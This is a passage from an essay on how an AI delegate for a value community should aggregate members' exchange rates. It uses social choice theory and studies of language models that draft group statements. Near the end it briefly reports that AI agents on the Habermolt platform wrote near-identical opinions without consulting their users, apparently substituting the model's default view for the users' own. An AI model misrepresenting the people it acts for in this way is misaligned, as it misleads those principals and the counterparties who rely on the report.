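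Those who belong only to A may complain that people who belong to both communities are using A's votes to help B. Tanasoca (2018), in *Multiple Citizenship and Collective Decision Making*, raises a related worry that dual citizens may bring different frames of reference to a community and make its decisions less coherent. But people in both communities needn't be disloyal to either. They care about wilderness and think this trade is worth making. They could also help a mediator find a deal, because they know from their own case what might satisfy both sides.

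People who belong to both communities also have the most to lose from tough delegates. If the two delegates' floors are too high to allow a deal, such a person loses as a member of each community, after adding to the weight of both delegates. She is like Ord's two colleagues, who make opposing donations, except that she makes both donations herself.

She could choose one side for that negotiation, though this would hide half of what she cares about. The 100 people who belong to both communities could instead send a third delegate, so that each delegate acts for 100 people and nobody is on both sides. Having a delegate for each combination of memberships is manageable with two communities, but ten communities have 1,023 possible combinations. At the very least, both delegates should tell her that she is on both sides, since she may have joined each community long before the two had anything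 to bargain over.

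## What rate of exchange between values should the delegate use?

Once a community has settled who its members are, its delegate can return to the counterparty's offer of 3 units of suffering prevented for each unit of wilderness. Economists call a member's exchange rate a marginal rate of substitution, the amount of one good that would just make up for losing a little of another. The word "marginal" matters because people's rates usually change as a good becomes scarce. Someone who would give up the first hundred acres of a forest for little in return may want far more for the last hundred.

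Fixed rates, as before, are the simplest place to start. Of the 100 members, 40 need 1 unit of suffering prevented in exchange for each unit of wilderness, 35 need 2 and 25 need 10.

### Five rates from the same members

The obvious rule is to take the mean, which is (40 × 1 + 35 × 2 + 25 × 10) / 100, or 3.6. The offer is lower, so a delegate using the mean refuses it. The median is 2, so a delegate using the median accepts. The geometric mean, which multiplies the hundred rates together and takes the hundredth root, is about 2.27.

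Another rule gives each member one unit of weight to divide between the two goods. A member with a rate of 2 values a unit of wilderness twice as much as a unit of suffering prevented, so they put two-thirds of their weight on wilderness and one-third on preventing suffering. A member with a rate of 10 puts ten-elevenths on wilderness. In total, wilderness gets about 66.1 units of weight and preventing suffering gets 33.9, which makes the group's rate 1.95.

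The delegate could also ask the reverse question: how much wilderness would you give up to prevent one unit of suffering? The answers are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and their mean is about 0.53. This is the same as requiring about 1.9 units of suffering to be prevented for each unit of wilderness given up.

| Rule | Group's rate | Answer to an offer of 3 | Group's rate if the 25 refuse any price |
|---|---|---|---|
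| Mean, measured in suffering | 3.6 | Refuse | Infinite |
| Geometric mean | 2.27 | Accept | Infinite |
| Median | 2 | Accept | 2 |
| Weights that sum to one | 1.95 | Accept | 2.16 |
| Mean, measured in wilderness | 1.67 | Accept | 1.74 |

The two means give opposite results even though each member's values stay the same. Measured in suffering, 40 members gain 2 each, 35 gain 1 each and 25 lose 7 each, for a total loss of 60. Measured in wilderness, preventing 3 units of suffering is worth 3 units to each of the 40, 1.5 to each of the 35 and 0.3 to each of the 25. Subtracting the unit of wilderness given up leaves +2, +0.5 and −0.7 each, for a total gain of 80.

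Measuring in suffering implicitly assumes that preventing a unit of suffering is equally valuable to every member, which implies that the 25 care ten times as much about wilderness as the 40 do. Measuring in wilderness instead assumes that a unit of wilderness is equally valuable to every member, which implies that the 25 care a tenth as much about suffering as the 40 do. The members' exchange rates are equally consistent with both assumptions.

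The median avoids this problem. Reversing the question reverses the order of the members, but the same people stay in the middle. The geometric mean also gives the same answer both ways. The rule with weights that sum to one avoids this problem too, but it has a similar one, because its answer depends on the size of the units. If the delegate measured wilderness in pieces one-twentieth as large, the rule would give a rate of 3.1 per original unit and the delegate would refuse the offer.

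The choice of rule also determines which members get their way. With the mean measured in suffering, the 25 do, and would even if they needed only 8 units each. The median favours the 75, even if the 25 needed a million each. The mean measured in wilderness favours the 40. A delegate using it would accept an offer of 1.8, which 60 of the 100 members think is too low.

### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

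In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that looks as though it should settle the matter. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an accessible version. It has these premises:

- Each person evaluates risky options according to expected utility theory. This means that numbers, called utilities, can represent how good each outcome is for them, and that they rank gambles by the average utility, weighted by probability.
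- The group's evaluations also follow expected utility theory.
- If one option is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group. If it is also better for someone, it is better for the group.

According to the theorem, if everyone agrees on the probabilities, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use two people, Ann and Bob, to show why individual values are added together. Both like coconuts least, but Ann is fond of apples and Bob of strawberries. In one coin toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so the tosses must be equally good for the group. If the outcome where both get coconuts has a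 value of zero, the value of pleasing both people must therefore equal the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone.

Ann's weight is how good it is for the group to please her alone, so that she gets a banana while Bob gets a coconut. The premises don't determine this weight. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2018), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, point out that Harsanyi's original version allowed negative weights, because it required only that the group be indifferent whenever all its members were. The stronger premise above makes every weight positive. To make the weights equal, d'Aspremont and Mongin add a condition that swapping people's utilities makes no difference. But this helps only if a unit of utility means the same for each person, which the members' exchange rates don't show.

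In the nature community, three of the rules in the table are equal-weight sums on different scales. Setting the value of a unit of suffering prevented at 1 for everyone gives a rate of 3.6, setting the value of a unit of wilderness at 1 gives 1.67, and making the two values add up to 1 gives 1.95. Other positive weights could give any rate between 1 and 10. The theorem rules out a rate of 12, which no member would want, but it doesn't determine whether the delegate should accept the offer of 3.

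The median of 2 is also within these limits, but the delegate could get it from a weighted sum only by choosing the weights after seeing everyone's rates. As d'Aspremont and Mongin explain, the philosopher and economist Amartya Sen objected that a rule whose weights depend on the utilities it adds up isn't really utilitarian.

Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that a group that only slightly violates the last premise still ends up close to a weighted sum. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that acts for many people, and it too leaves their weights unspecified.

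### Why a group may not have one stable rate

Economists often draw a community indifference curve, which joins the combinations of goods that a group regards as equally good. The slope of the curve at any point would be the group's exchange rate. Samuelson (1956), in *Social Indifference Curves*, proved that such curves don't generally exist. The economist Pierre Lemieux explains in a blog post that this is because how good a total is for a group depends partly on who gets what, so the total alone doesn't determine a rate.

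Suppose each of the 100 members owns one parcel of wild land and can sell it at the counterparty's price of 3. The 40 and the 35 sell, and the 25 don't, so the community gives up 75 parcels. Now suppose the 25 own two parcels each and the other 75 members own the remaining 50 between them. The community has the same land, members and values as before, but it gives up only 50 parcels.

Samuelson found two cases in which the curve is valid. Either everyone has the same preferences and these don't change as people get richer, or a government constantly redistributes income to keep social welfare as high as possible. W. M. Gorman found a looser condition, under which people can differ in what they buy but must all spend an extra dollar in the same way, so that moving money between them leaves the group's total purchases unchanged. The nature community is far from meeting this condition, since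 the 40 and the 25 would do opposite things with an extra parcel.

Tibor Scitovsky had earlier suggested holding each person's level of satisfaction fixed and finding the smallest totals of goods that would maintain it. This produces a curve, but a different division of the same goods produces a different curve, and the two can cross.

More recent work is also discouraging. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, show that one agent can inherit the structure of a population's preferences only if individual utilities meet strong restrictions, including being linear in what people receive. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, criticises macroeconomists for treating a varied group as a single maximising person, which he says usually misleads them.

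Value communities are partly protected from this problem because they mostly bargain over things that nobody divides up, such as a wild forest. Once a community has fixed its members' weights, it has an exchange rate for these goods. The problem returns when a deal involves things members hold separately, such as their own land or donations.

Even then, the rate can change during a deal. If every member's rate doubles once half the land has gone, the median rises from 2 to 4, so the offer of 3 is good for the first half of the land and bad for the second. The delegate therefore needs a schedule of rates for different amounts of land.

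### Majorities that go round in circles

With two goods and fixed rates, majority voting gives consistent answers because members can be ordered by their rates, and anyone who accepts an offer can expect everyone with a lower rate to accept it too. A third good can break this ordering.

Suppose the counterparty adds a different offer, to restore one unit of river for each unit of wilderness. The 40 value a unit of river at 4 units of suffering prevented, the 35 at 1 and the 25 at 5. The table shows each member's gain or loss, measured in suffering prevented.

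| Members | No deal | Suffering deal | River deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | +2 | +3 |
| 35 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 25 | 0 | −7 | −5 |

The suffering deal beats no deal by 75 votes to 25. The river deal beats the suffering deal by 65 to 35, because the 25 who preferred no deal dislike the river deal less. But no deal beats the river deal by 60 to 40, so whichever option the delegate chooses, a majority would prefer another.

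If the delegate holds two votes in a row, the option that is introduced last always wins. A counterparty that wanted the river deal could propose the suffering deal first, wait for the community to approve it, and then offer the river deal as an improvement. The community would end up with a deal that 60 of its members think is worse than nothing.

*A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (Arrow, 1950) used a cycle like this to introduce a much more general result. In its usual modern form, Arrow's theorem shows that when there are three or more options, no rule based only on people's rankings can always produce a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options without regard to the others, and avoid making one person a dictator.

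Asking members how strongly they feel isn't enough to avoid the impossibility. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, prove that it also holds when people report utilities, provided that small changes in those utilities can't abruptly change the group's preferences. *Social Welfare Function and Social Indifference Surfaces* (1971) still finds an impossibility when groups rank only their total goods, ignoring who gets what.

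The delegate could use the median rate for each good separately. The median rates are 2 units of suffering prevented for a unit of wilderness and 4 for a unit of river. A delegate using these rates never has cyclic preferences, and it chooses the river deal. But no member holds both rates, and 60 members would prefer no deal.

When several goods are at stake, the delegate has to compare how much different members care, or the community has to choose a voting procedure in advance. If the delegate or the counterparty decides the order of the votes, it also decides the outcome.

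### Adding up or multiplying

If the community does compare how much its members care, it could multiply their gains, as the Nash bargaining solution does for two parties, instead of adding them.

Suppose a counterparty will pay for 100 units of restoration, divided however the community likes between forests and rivers. Sixty members care only about forests and 40 care only about rivers. Each member's gain is the number of units that go to the cause they care about. The sum of the gains is largest when forests get all 100 units, whereas the product is largest when forests get 60 and rivers get 40. Giving forests everything would make the product zero, because the members who care about rivers would gain nothing.

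In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested people's preferences among these. They asked American adults to imagine that a health department wanted their views on three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and to choose the "best compromise". The proposals would shorten waits or journeys, lengthen lives or make medical visits cheaper.

In one example, the first proposal would save the three groups $51, $1 and $1 per visit. The second would save them $1, $101 and $101, and the third would save each group $51. The second proposal has the largest sum of savings, $203 against $153 for the third, but the third has the largest product, 132,651 against 10,201 for the second.

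When the two rules disagreed, people mostly chose the product's proposal. Without charts, 54% of responses matched the product's choice and 17% matched the sum's. With charts, between 67% and 76% matched the product's choice. One chart showed each proposal as an area, so the proposal with the highest sum looked biggest, yet people who saw only this chart still chose the product's proposal 76% of the time. The product also did better than both a sum with a penalty for inequality and a rule based only on the worst-off group.

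The result without charts is less reliable. When both rules picked the same proposal, only 42% of responses agreed with them, not much better than the 33% expected from guessing. The two rules also disagreed in only 0.7% to 15% of cases in the three existing datasets that Moore and colleagues examined.

A bigger obstacle to using this result for the 100 members is that every proposal in the study gave every group at least a small gain, whereas the offer of 3 makes 25 members worse off than no deal. The product rule applies only to deals in which nobody loses, so it effectively gives every member a veto and would reject any price below 10. The study doesn't show whether people would still like the product rule if it let a quarter of a group block the rest, or how they think a community should protect members who lose.

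Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, objects to the product for a different reason. Suppose two people both want an item that can't be divided. Under the Nash solution, an arbitrator should toss a coin, and the toss counts as strictly better than giving the item to either person. But under expected utility theory, a gamble can't be better than its best possible outcome.

Peitler proposes rescaling each person's utility to run from 0 for no deal to 1 for their best available deal, then adding the results. This prevents people from gaining influence by using bigger numbers. However, a new option can change everyone's scale and so alter how the group ranks the old options.

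Peitler thinks coin tosses seem appealing partly because they stop a biased arbitrator from favouring someone, but sets this reason aside by assuming that the arbitrator is unbiased. Members who have handed their bargaining to an AI may not want to assume that it is unbiased. If two halves of a community want to save different forests and the delegate can save only one, a public coin toss seems sensible.

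### Members who won't name a price

Some members may refuse to give an exchange rate because they treat a value as sacred, meaning they won't trade any of it for other things. If one member's rate is infinite, the mean rate measured in suffering is infinite too, so one person can block every deal. The median doesn't change even if all 25 refuse to give a rate. If each member's weights must sum to one, the group's rate rises only from 1.95 to 2.16, because each of the 25 can give wilderness a weight of at most one.

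None of these results is obviously right, and the choice between them depends on what the refusal means. A member with an infinite rate would reject even a one-in-a-billion risk to a single acre, however much suffering that would prevent. Expected utility theory excludes preferences like this, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover them. Probably few members would go that far, since people accept small risks to forests whenever they light a campfire or drive to a trailhead. The delegate could ask about such risks, and might find that some members who refused have very high but finite rates.

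Other refusals are narrower than they sound, and a single question about price would not reveal their limits. A member may regard one ancient forest as sacred but be willing to bargain over the rest. The community can then put that forest off limits and let the delegate trade other land. Another member may find it insulting to sell wilderness for money, but not mind giving up some of it to save a larger forest or prevent suffering.

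If members can put places off limits, some will list everything they would like to keep. The community could let each member name a tenth of the land, then protect the tenth that the most members named. This would protect a place that many people hold sacred, but not one that matters to only one person.

Some members may sincerely believe that every acre is sacred. Any finite exchange rate between land and other values would misrepresent their view, but a delegate that refused every deal giving up land would fail the other members. No method of averaging members' rates can resolve this conflict, so the question becomes what the community owes the people it overrules.

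### Exaggerated answers

Members who know how the delegate will use their answers may not answer honestly. When the mean is measured in suffering, one of the 25 could single-handedly raise the group's rate from 3.6 to 13.5 by claiming to need 1,000 units instead of 10. Members who want the deal can't lower the rate as much, because the lowest rate they can claim is zero. Even if all 40 claimed zero, the mean would be 3.2, and the delegate would refuse the offer.

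Measuring in wilderness reverses the advantage. One of the 40 could claim they would give up 1,000 units of wilderness to prevent one unit of suffering, which would cut the group's rate from 1.67 to about 0.09.

The median is much harder to manipulate. A member who needs 10 is already above it, so claiming 1,000 changes nothing. Claiming less than 2 could only move the median further from what that member wants. If each member's weights must sum to one, members can still exaggerate, but each has only one unit of weight to distribute.

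This protection works only if the delegate uses the median solely to decide whether to accept the best offer it can get. Suppose instead that the counterparty would give up to 6, and the two sides settle halfway between that and the community's rate. With a community rate of 2, they agree on 4. If the 35 all claim to need 5, the median becomes 5 and the agreed rate rises to 5.5. By misreporting their values, they have made their delegate tougher, with the same risk of no deal. The delegate should therefore keep the members' rates private and decide separately how much to ask for.

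Peitler describes a procedure that punishes exaggeration. Everyone proposes a deal and gives a number between 0 and 1 for how good it would be for each person. If the proposals differ, the one with the highest total goes to each person in turn, who can accept the deal or take an outcome whose value to them equals their number in the proposal. If a proposal exaggerates how much someone would like the deal, that person does better by rejecting it, and everyone else gets only what they would have had without a deal.

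This procedure is clever, but it's hard to see how a wilderness community could use it. It must be able to give one person a good outcome while the others get nothing. If the reward is a forest that stays wild, everyone who cares about the forest gets the same outcome.

For a simple choice between accepting and refusing, the median seems to be the best single number. It doesn't depend on the units, and members gain little by lying about their rates. But it has a serious drawback: it doesn't reflect how much the 25 lose.

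### A range of acceptable deals

The delegate's mandate could set two exchange rates instead of one. The delegate would accept offers above the higher rate, refuse those below the lower rate and consult the members about anything in between.

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon provide a theoretical basis for this in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*. They let both individuals and the group leave some pairs of options unranked. The group then has a set of weighted sums instead of one, and prefers one option to another only when all the sums in the set agree. If the nature community allowed every possible set of positive weights, its delegate could accept offers of 10 or more and refuse offers of 1 or less, but would have to ask about offers in between.

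A narrower range is more useful. Under all five rules in the first table, the delegate would accept an offer above 3.6 and refuse one below 1.67. The community could use these two numbers as its limits, so the delegate would ask about the offer of 3 but could accept 4 without asking. The 25 would still object to 4, so the community might want a higher upper limit for land that it could never get back.

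Members may also be unsure of their own rates. Someone who has never had to compare a forest with animals' suffering might say "somewhere between 1 and 3". In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) study groups whose members reserve judgement in this way, and argue that when members agree that they can't decide, the group should respect that agreement. In their main result, each combination of the members' possible utilities has a corresponding weighted sum for the group, so the members' uncertainty carries over to the group.

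If every member's true rate could be up to 50% lower or higher than the one they gave, the median could be anywhere from 1 to 3, and the mean measured in suffering anywhere from 1.8 to 5.4. The delegate shouldn't report a median of 2 or a mean of 3.6 as though the members were certain.

A range has its own dangers. If the counterparty learns where the range begins, it will make its offers there. The delegate could also do harm through a series of deals that each look acceptable. Suppose it gives up a unit of wilderness to prevent 2 units of suffering, and later gets the same unit back by letting 3.5 units of suffering happen. Both rates are between 1.67 and 3.6, so the members might approve each deal when the delegate asks. The community then has as much wilderness as it started with, but there are 1.5 more units of suffering. To prevent this, the delegate has to add each new deal to the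 earlier ones and show members the combined result before they decide.

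## Can language models write a mandate that members accept as theirs?

Besides a range of exchange rates, a mandate has to specify which places are off limits, what the delegate may promise, and how it should describe the members to the other side. A hundred people can't easily write such a document together. Usually a few draft it and the rest vote yes or no, so a wording that most members would have preferred may never be put to a vote.

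A language model could instead read what every member has written and draft a text for all of them. Most research on this covers political questions such as abortion policy, where nobody had to sign a deal afterwards.

### Voting when a model writes the options

Ordinary voting rules choose from a fixed list of options. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Brexit referendum, which offered British voters the status quo or a clean break with the European Union, although something in between might have had more support. In generative social choice, the options are all the statements that anyone could write on the subject, and a language model looks for good ones.

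Nobody could rate every possible statement, so the method relies on two kinds of request to the model:

- A discriminative query names a person and a statement, and asks how highly that person would rate the statement.
- A generative query names a group and a number r, and asks for the statement whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible.

The number r controls how widely the statement has to appeal. In a group of 100, setting r to 100 means pleasing the least satisfied person, which tends to produce a statement limited to what everyone can accept. Setting r to 20 means finding a statement that any group of 20 people all rate highly, whatever the other 80 think of it.

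The method produces a slate, which is a short list of statements that together represent the group. For 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people, and the algorithm works like this:

1. Use a generative query to find the statement that 20 people would rate as highly as possible, and add it to the slate.
2. Use discriminative queries to find the 20 people who like that statement most, and set them aside, since they now have a statement.
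3. Repeat with the remaining 80 people, then 60, until everyone has a statement.

Fish and colleagues prove that if the model answers every query perfectly, the slate satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. This means that people can be matched to statements, with an equal share of people for each statement, so that no group has a justified complaint. A group has a justified complaint if it is at least as big as one share and all its members would rate the same other statement at or above a certain level, while each rates their own matched statement below that level.

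Suppose the nature community wants a slate of four statements, each representing 25 members. The table shows how members would rate three possible statements on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Members | Open: "Trade whenever it does more good than harm" | Cautious: "Trade only for clear gains" | Strict: "Keep the land wild except in an emergency" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 35 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 25 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

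In its first three rounds, the algorithm can choose each of these statements once, each time setting aside 25 people who rate the chosen statement 6. This leaves 15 people from the group of 40 and 10 from the group of 35. For these 25, the algorithm could repeat the open statement, which the 10 rate 4, or the model might write a compromise that all 25 rate 5.

A slate with no strict statement would fail the test, because the 25 strict members would all rate such a statement 6 but would be matched with one they rate 1 or below. A slate with the open statement, the cautious one and two versions of the strict one would also fail, because at least 25 of the other members would have to be matched with a strict statement, though they would all rate the open one 4 or higher. Without the requirement of equal shares, this second slate would pass because everyone likes something on it, even though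 half the statements would represent only a quarter of the members.

Fish and colleagues show that it is sometimes impossible to meet a stronger condition, under which no group of 25 could all prefer some other statement to their own, even slightly. This is because preferences can form cycles here, as they can in majority votes.

Large communities pose another difficulty, since a generative query may need everyone's views in one prompt. Fish and colleagues prove that if preferences can take any form, no fast procedure can guarantee a balanced slate when the model can read the views of only an eighth of the people at a time. Real opinions usually have more structure. If people differ along a few dimensions, such as from religious to secular, a random sample is very likely to be enough, and its size needn't grow with the population.

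### Testing the statements on people

For a later version of the paper, Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy in August 2024. They recruited 100 US residents, chosen to reflect the population by gender and voting in the 2020 election. Each person answered four questions in their own words, summed up their view in three sentences, and rated five example statements on a scale from 0 to 6. OpenAI's GPT-4o handled the queries.

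When Fish and colleagues hid one of a person's ratings, the model predicted it with an average error of 0.93 points. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87% of the time. It was worse at identifying people who could agree with each other, so the researchers used a clustering method to find like-minded people and had GPT-4o write for them.

Three of the five resulting statements favoured abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal abortion in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated each statement, and Fish and colleagues assigned 20 people to each one to make the average rating as high as possible. Eighty-four people rated their assigned statement as capturing their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

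A much simpler method did almost as well. GPT-4o read everyone's answers and wrote five statements in a single step, and 78 people felt excellently or exceptionally represented by them. Fish and colleagues also looked for groups with a justified complaint, using the statements on each slate to challenge the other. The largest such group had 5 people for the algorithm's slate and 9 for the simpler one, and a group would have needed 20 people to break the rule. Most of the quality seems to have come from the model's writing, but the algorithm adds a clear standard that members could hold the slate to.

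One group's answers produced the slate, and a different group rated it. So the pilot is good evidence that the statements fit American opinion, but it didn't test whether anyone would accept a text written from their own words.

### A word limit and a fallible model

In a sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words and give each person control of an equal share. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, giving both views equal space would mislead readers, so the new rule gives the majority view nine-tenths of the text. In a 200-word text for the nature community, the 25 strict members would control 50 words.

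The original proof assumed a model that never makes mistakes. Boehmer and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that shrinks as the model's errors grow. If the model can be relied on only to find statements with 80% of the support that the best possible statement would get, the guarantee protects the 25 strict members' claim to a statement of up to 40 words, not 50. If the model can also misjudge anyone's rating by one level, each strict member could end up two levels worse off than they should be, because the model might underestimate their rating of the statement they want and overestimate their rating of the one they get. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss from this second kind of error.

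These are worst cases, and the slates did much better in simulations. But there is no guaranteed limit on the size of GPT-4o's errors, so a community couldn't work out how much protection it had.

Boehmer and colleagues also built a working system, PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), which needs only a word limit and some text from each person. They ran it on three sets of 80 online drug reviews, two about a birth control drug and one about an obesity drug, and on comments from 41 people in a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. The word limits were equivalent to two words per reviewer and four per Bowling Green participant.

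PROSE's slates had average ratings of 3.39 to 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.54 to 3.28 for four simpler methods. Boehmer and colleagues then checked 100 alternative statements against each slate. For PROSE's slates, 5% to 19% of these statements gave some group a justified complaint, compared with 13% to 68% for the simpler methods. One such statement is enough to break the rule, so by this measure all four of PROSE's slates broke it, though less badly than the others did.

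GPT-4o, rather than people, produced all of these ratings. It used a different prompt from the one PROSE used, and the two prompts' ratings agreed only weakly. For the obesity drug, one of the simpler methods gave GPT-4o the topic but none of the reviews, and its slate still scored 3.15 against PROSE's 3.39, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Apparently a model can write a slate that looks representative without reading anything by the people it represents.

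### The Habermas Machine

A slate of statements allows for disagreement, while Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine (2024) looks for one statement that a whole group will endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can write statements that a group accepts, using 5,734 people in the UK. In groups of about five, each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, a second predicted how each person would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings. The participants then ranked the best candidates themselves and criticized the winner in writing,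 and the system used their criticisms to write new statements for them to rank.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the study didn't measure how the machine compares with professionals. The criticism stage helped, since people chose the revised statement over the first one about two-thirds of the time.

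In 67% of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. This is the most relevant result for a mandate, because many people seem to have accepted the machine's text as theirs.

Part of the reason is that participants changed their minds. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Nothing similar happened when people only read and rated each other's opinions. Saward's worry that representatives help to create the wishes they report therefore applies here. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that political slant in the statements caused the shifts. Views also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so mediation in general may be the cause. Still, a community formed to defend an unusual value might not want its drafting process to make members' views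 more alike.

The machine gave minority opinions at least proportional weight on average. Minorities made up an average of 29% of a group, and their opinions received 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the statements revised after criticism. The same team found similar levels of endorsement and convergence in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population.

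Later work on AI in group discussions is less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups deciding how to divide money among charities felt about as well heard with an AI facilitator (4.4 on average) as without one (4.5). These were live conversations, so the result isn't a direct test of the Habermas Machine. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review, describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in AI-facilitated deliberation, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. That study didn't test actual AI statements, but it suggests that some members would reject a mandate because a machine wrote it, even if they would have liked the same words from a person.

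### Training models to settle conflicts of values

The Habermas Machine learned from people's ratings and rankings of statements. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a fairly small language model, Qwen3-14B, by having it negotiate with a copy of itself. Another model wrote 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposed roles, such as cutting costs and maximising quality. In each negotiation the two copies took opposite roles and had seven turns to agree on a plan.

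A second model judged whether they had agreed and scored the result on how far it expanded people's capacity to understand, act and help each other. If there was no agreement, the score was zero. Training then made dialogue that led to high scores more likely.

The agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of turns needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. On 100 new conflicts, a separate AI judge preferred the trained model's solutions to the original model's in 57% to 63% of the comparisons it decided consistently. A model trained towards the same values without negotiating did worse than the original. The improvement may therefore come from practice at negotiating, though Anantaprayoon and colleagues didn't separate the effect of practice from the effect of seeing so many conflicts.

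The researchers acknowledge that faster agreement may only mean premature compromise. In one of their examples, a client tells a therapist about a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One role prioritises confidentiality and the other prioritises justice for the prisoner. The trained model suggests guiding the client towards confessing voluntarily. An AI judge preferred this to the original model's answer, but if the client refuses, the therapist still has to choose between confidentiality and justice for the prisoner.

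The scoring is a bigger worry for a delegate than the examples. The nature community's delegate should walk away from an offer of 1, but a model that scores nothing for walking away may learn to avoid it. A better training signal would give a failed negotiation the value of the disagreement point, so that a bad deal scores lower than no deal.

### From a text to a deal

Even a perfect slate would describe the disagreement without resolving it. It would hold four statements, but the delegate has to give one answer to the offer of 3. The open statement suggests accepting the offer, and the strict one suggests refusing it.

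The members could vote for one of the four statements as the mandate, but the algorithm writes each one to suit a quarter of the members, and the rest may dislike it. In the abortion pilot, people gave their own matched statement an average rating of 5.31, compared with 2.74 across all ten statements from both slates.

A slate is more useful for describing the members to the counterparty, because the strict members would recognise their own view in it. The counterparty would also learn that a quarter of the community will probably object to any deal, which it may want to know before relying on the agreement.

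Slates could also help with deals that divide into parts. Boehmer and colleagues note that their model fits participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend some of a city's money, with projects in place of statements and money in place of words. In the earlier example of 60 members who care only about forests and 40 who care only about rivers, this rule would split the restoration 60 to 40, just as multiplying the members' gains did. Boehmer and colleagues thought GPT-4o couldn't invent new projects within a budget, though later models may manage it. The approach doesn't help with a decision that can't be divided, such as whether to dam a single canyon.

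A single consensus text has the opposite problem, because everyone can agree to it without settling anything. All 100 members could sincerely give the top rating to "We will give up wilderness only when this prevents enough suffering to justify the loss", even though their thresholds for "enough" range from 1 unit to 10. The delegate would have unanimous support and still not know whether to accept an offer of 3 units. "We will accept 3 units or more" would settle that question, but 25 members would reject it.

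Asking people how strongly they agree doesn't solve this. A rating measures how well a sentence fits someone's view, and a member who needs 10 units can give the vague sentence the same rating of 6 as a member who needs 1. The algorithm in the abortion pilot also uses only the order of the ratings, so it can't account for how much the 25 would lose from a deal. The delegate has to ask about trade-offs separately, as numbers or as choices between specific deals.

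Some evidence suggests that vagueness is common in practice. On the Habermolt platform, AI agents write and rank statements for their users. Low and colleagues had two AI judges score the winning statements on a scale from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy), and the averages were 2.2 and 1.5. When Low and colleagues told a model to be specific, its statements scored 3.9 and 2.9.

They conclude that a statement has to give up some support to become more specific. That is plausible, but the two judges disagreed about how much. The judges compared each statement with an ordinary one that a model had written in a single step. One judge rated the specific statement as representing users better in only 26% of comparisons. The other did so in 87%, not far below the 93% it gave the platform's own winners. If the second judge is right, a delegate could have a specific mandate without losing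 much support. Only the users could say which judge was right, and they didn't rate the statements.

### Bland, biased or invented agreement

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), written by the designers of the Habermas Machine, raises some of the same concerns. It warns that seeking endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements, and adds that it is already hard to check whether a text based on 1,000 opinions includes some that the model made up.

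Others object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, so a machine that maximises it may work against the kind of discussion he wanted. The original study offers a partial answer, that a group statement can report a range of opinions and people may endorse it as a fair record of their disagreement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that a different prompt could make the machine highlight where people disagree. That would be more useful to a delegate than a bland consensus, because the delegate needs to know which concessions will divide the members. Because the prompt shapes what the machine reports, whoever writes it has a lot of influence over what the community appears to want.

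Models can also make members seem to agree when they don't. In one deliberation on Habermolt, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Across the platform, such opinions were more alike than those that agents wrote after interviewing their users on the topic. Low and colleagues suggest that the model's default view was replacing the user's. Giving agents longer profiles of their users didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

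The way a prompt describes a group can affect how much its agents agree. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams of AI agents answered questions from a standard test. When their first answers differed, they were more likely to end up unanimous if the prompt described their relationships as positive rather than negative. The prompt for a value community's agents would probably describe them as members of a group with shared aims, which might be enough to make some real disagreements disappear.

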